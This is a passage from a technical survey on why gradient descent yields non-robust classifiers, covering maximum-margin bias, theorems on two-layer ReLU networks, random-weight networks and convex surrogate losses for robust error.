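The guarantee does not cover other norms, because gradient descent maximizes the Euclidean margin whichever norm limits the adversary. Suppose the data are a positive example x, whose first coordinate is 10 and whose other 783 coordinates are 1, and a negative example at −x. Gradient descent converges to the direction w = x. An adversary can then flip the label by changing every coordinate by 883/793, or about 1.11. A halfspace that depends only on the first coordinate withstands changes of up to 10 per coordinate.

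Adversarial training helps, but it does not necessarily find the best halfspace for the max norm either. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies gradient descent on the logistic loss under max-norm attacks of size ρ, strengthening a 2020 result that required step sizes exponentially small in √d. In the limit, training finds the w of Euclidean length 1 that maximises the smallest value of y(w·x) − ρ‖w‖₁ over the training examples, so the solution depends on both the Euclidean and ℓ₁ norms. In the example with 784 coordinates, training with ρ = 0.5 raises the max-norm radius only from 1.11 to 1.21. With ρ = 1, the 783 small weights vanish and the radius reaches 10.

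### A margin measured in weights

A two-layer ReLU network computes f(x) = Σ vⱼ relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Let θ be the list of all its weights and thresholds. Scaling up θ never changes a label, so again only its direction matters. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, studied the direction under gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly, θ converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of

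minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Such a point need not be even a local minimum. More importantly for robustness, ‖θ‖ does not determine how quickly the score changes as x moves. For a halfspace, that rate equals ‖w‖, but for a network it depends on which neurons are active near x and whether their effects reinforce or cancel each other.

The table compares three networks on inputs with 10,000 coordinates. The inputs form 16 tight clusters, eight positive and eight negative, whose centres μⱼ are orthogonal to one another and each 100 from the origin. All three networks have a margin of exactly 1 at every centre. Their output weights are initially +1 for positive neurons and −1 for negative ones. We then rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise the sum of squared weights.

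| Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights | Shortest move to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One per cluster: relu(μⱼ·x/5,000 − 1) | 32 | 50 |
| One per cluster, no threshold: relu(μⱼ·x/10,000) | 0.32 | 33 |
| One per class: relu(Σμⱼ·x/10,000), summed over the class | 0.11 | 25 |

The most robust network has by far the largest weights. Near each centre, only one of its neurons is on, and an input must move a distance of 50 to switch on any other. A network with one neuron per class is vulnerable to many small changes made together. Starting from a positive centre, the adversary moves the input 6.25 against each of the eight positive centre directions and 6.25 along each of the eight negative ones. The input moves a total distance of only 25, but each of the 16 changes lowers the score by 1/16, so together they lower it by 1.

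The best halfspace for these clusters also has a robust radius of 25, so a network that averages its clusters is as robust as a linear classifier can be here, but only half as robust as the first network in the table. With k clusters at distance √d from the origin, the averaging network has a radius of √(d/k) and the first network has a radius of √d/2, so the gap widens as k grows.

### Two theorems about the limit

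Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens at every KKT point for certain training sets. The m training inputs lie at distance √d from the origin, and any two are nearly at right angles. More precisely, if p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). At least a share c of the examples has each label. Then a single vector

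z = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ), of length at most of order √(d/(c²m)),

flips every training example: subtracting z flips the positive ones and adding it flips the negative ones. If m is proportional to d and p stays bounded, the length of z stays bounded while the inputs have length √d.

The KKT conditions explain why one vector is enough. Under them, each neuron's incoming weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. This vector points towards positive examples and away from negative ones if the neuron's output weight is positive, and the reverse if it is negative. Subtracting z lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every neuron with a negative one. At first this may only bring the neurons with negative output weights up to their thresholds, but after that, subtracting any more of z lowers the score.

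A robust network with only m hidden neurons exists for the same data. Suppose the inner product of any two different training inputs is at most qd, where q is less than 1. Neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/(d(1 − q)) and a threshold that makes its weighted sum 1 at xⱼ. The sum is at most −1 at every other training input. Moving a training input by a distance of (1 − q)√d/4 changes each neuron's sum by at most ½, so the neuron that is on stays on and the others stay off. Flipping the label therefore takes a longer move. The negative theorem holds for every width, so it applies to trained networks of this same width and to much wider ones.

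That theorem covers only training inputs, and it generally requires fewer of them than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets by training networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted class of all of these. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

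Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Their data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. For random centres and noise of size 1, k can be as large as about √d, up to logarithmic factors. With at least k ln² d training examples, every KKT network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but moving an input by a fixed vector of length at most of order √(d/(c²k)) changes the predicted label for nearly all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate, and changing its label for an input requires moving that input by more than √d/8.

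The trained network generalises well, and more data of the same kind does not make it robust, so overfitting does not explain the failure. The result also matches real attacks, in which one perturbation often works on many images and on several networks. But the theorem applies as the number of clusters grows, so it gives no useful gap for two or three clusters. The data are also linearly separable with high probability, and Frei and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to data with more clusters, which no halfspace can separate.

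### What happens before the limit

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse gradient descent itself, run for a finite number of steps on similar clusters. They train only the first layer, start from very small random weights, and assume that d is at least of order k¹⁰. Each positive neuron's weights converge to a multiple of the average of the positive centres, and each negative neuron's to a multiple of the average of the negative centres. This is the third network in the table, repeated across many neurons. Its accuracy under attack is close to zero once the adversary can move inputs by a large enough multiple of √(d/k).

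Reaching the exact limit can take very long even when the limit is robust. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied the network relu(w₁x + b₁) − relu(w₂x + b₂) on a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent does converge to it. Late in training the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

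The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t, so the boundary approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t, as it does for linear classifiers. If the constant is 1 and t is the number of steps times the step size, the boundary is about 0.07 from its best position at t = 10⁶ and doesn't get within 0.01 until t is about 10⁴³.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, which is fair if we need the optimal radius, but a boundary at 0.07 already has 93% of it. In this small example, the slow rate reduces robustness much less than averaging does on clustered data.

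### Changing the activation or the labels

The averaging depends on the ReLU. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024), the hidden neurons instead output

relu(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. When training starts from tiny weights, each neuron first turns towards a direction in which its total response to its own class is large. With eight centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, the average direction has a cosine of 1/√8 with each. A neuron of length 1 in that direction has a total response of 8 · (1/√8)^p, while one that points at a single centre has a total response of 1. The average direction therefore gives a larger response for p = 1 (2.83), an equal one for p = 2, and a smaller one for p = 3 (0.35).

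Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that for p > 2, gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust network without adversarial examples in training. Cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other are √2 apart, so no classifier can reliably withstand moves of half that distance, √2/2 or about 0.71. The trained network withstands moves arbitrarily close to that length if the clusters are tight enough, whereas a ReLU network fails at about 1/√k. On the scale of the 16-cluster example, the radius would rise from 25 to about 71.

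The proof uses the squared loss and covers a limited period of training. It also assumes that the starting weights are small and that every centre is clearly closest to at least one neuron of its class. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet the second assumption, though they worked in experiments. In one test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, p = 3 gave a nearly optimal network. A four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh activations failed.

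More detailed labels can also help. Li and colleagues proved that when each training example is labelled with its cluster, each neuron in a ReLU network learns one cluster centre. Adding the network's probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones gives a two-class classifier with a robust radius of order √d. Gradient descent finds this robust network even though another network fits the same labels almost perfectly and fails at perturbations of size √(d/k).

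Experiments on real images give similar results, although images do not satisfy the assumptions. Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained on the two group labels. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits and found that robustness to max-norm attacks rose with p, without reducing ordinary accuracy. But the neurons did not each learn one digit, so the cluster theory does not fully explain the gain.

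### Networks with random weights

Before training, a network behaves much more like a halfspace. If an input x has length √d and a halfspace's weights w are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the score w·x has a standard normal distribution. Since ‖w‖ is close to 1, x lies within distance 2 of the boundary about 95% of the time. By comparison, x has length 28 when d = 784. One step along w or −w, whichever moves the score toward zero, is enough to flip the label.

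The same attack works on a wide two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian weights. With standard scaling, the network's score has variance ½ and its gradient at x has length about √½. The score divided by the gradient's length is again approximately standard normal, so if the score is close to linear along the gradient, a step of about the same length flips the label. This near-linearity is hard to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score.

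Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, solved this by conditioning on Wx, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. Wx determines which neurons are on at x. The part of W that acts at right angles to x is independent of Wx, so it remains random. They prove that for any fixed x of length √d, one gradient step much shorter than x flips the sign of the network's output with probability approaching 1 as the dimension and the width grow.

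Earlier theorems limited the network's width. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham's theorem required each layer of a ReLU network to be much narrower than the one before. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues covered two-layer ReLU networks with up to about exp(d^0.24) neurons, and two-layer networks with smooth activations at any width below exponential in d. Peter Bartlett, Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri extended the result to ReLU networks of any constant depth, with layers of up to exp(d^c) neurons for some small c. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width for two-layer and multilayer networks with a broad family of activations.

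These theorems describe networks at the start of training. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the proofs do not apply afterwards.

### Convex losses and robust error

Gradient methods cannot minimise a count of robust errors directly, so they minimise a surrogate loss such as the logistic loss. A surrogate is *calibrated* if minimising it also minimises the error. For ordinary classification, the logistic and hinge losses are calibrated when the class of classifiers is rich enough. Han Bao, Clayton Scott and Masashi Sugiyama proved in 2020 that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers.

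To see what goes wrong, recall the data with half the points at 0.05 (label +1), half at −0.05 (label −1) and shifts of up to 0.1, where "always +1" achieves the lowest robust error, one half. Because the adversary can move every point to 0, a score function f has an adversarial loss of at least

½φ(f(0)) + ½φ(−f(0)) ≥ φ(0)

for any convex loss φ. The halfspace with score 0.01x almost reaches this minimum. Its adversarial logistic loss is 0.6934, against a minimum of 0.6931, yet the adversary can flip both points, so its robust error is 1.

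In ordinary classification, a score near zero still gives one of the two labels. With an adversary, a score that changes sign near x counts as an error whichever label is correct, but a convex loss still gives it a low penalty, as a compromise between the labels. The ramp loss, which never exceeds 1, ranks the two classifiers correctly but is not convex. It is 1 for the halfspace and one half for "always +1" with a large enough score.

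Networks have the same problem. The inequality holds for any score function, and relu(0.01x) − relu(−0.01x) computes the same score as the halfspace.

Convex surrogates work better when a robust classifier exists. Every robust error has an adversarial logistic loss of at least log 2, so for both halfspaces and networks, the robust error rate is at most the average loss divided by log 2 (about 0.693). If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the training set and we can scale up its scores, the training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient methods with suitable step sizes can reach near-zero loss for a halfspace because the loss is convex in the weights, but a network's loss is not, and training may stall at a higher value.
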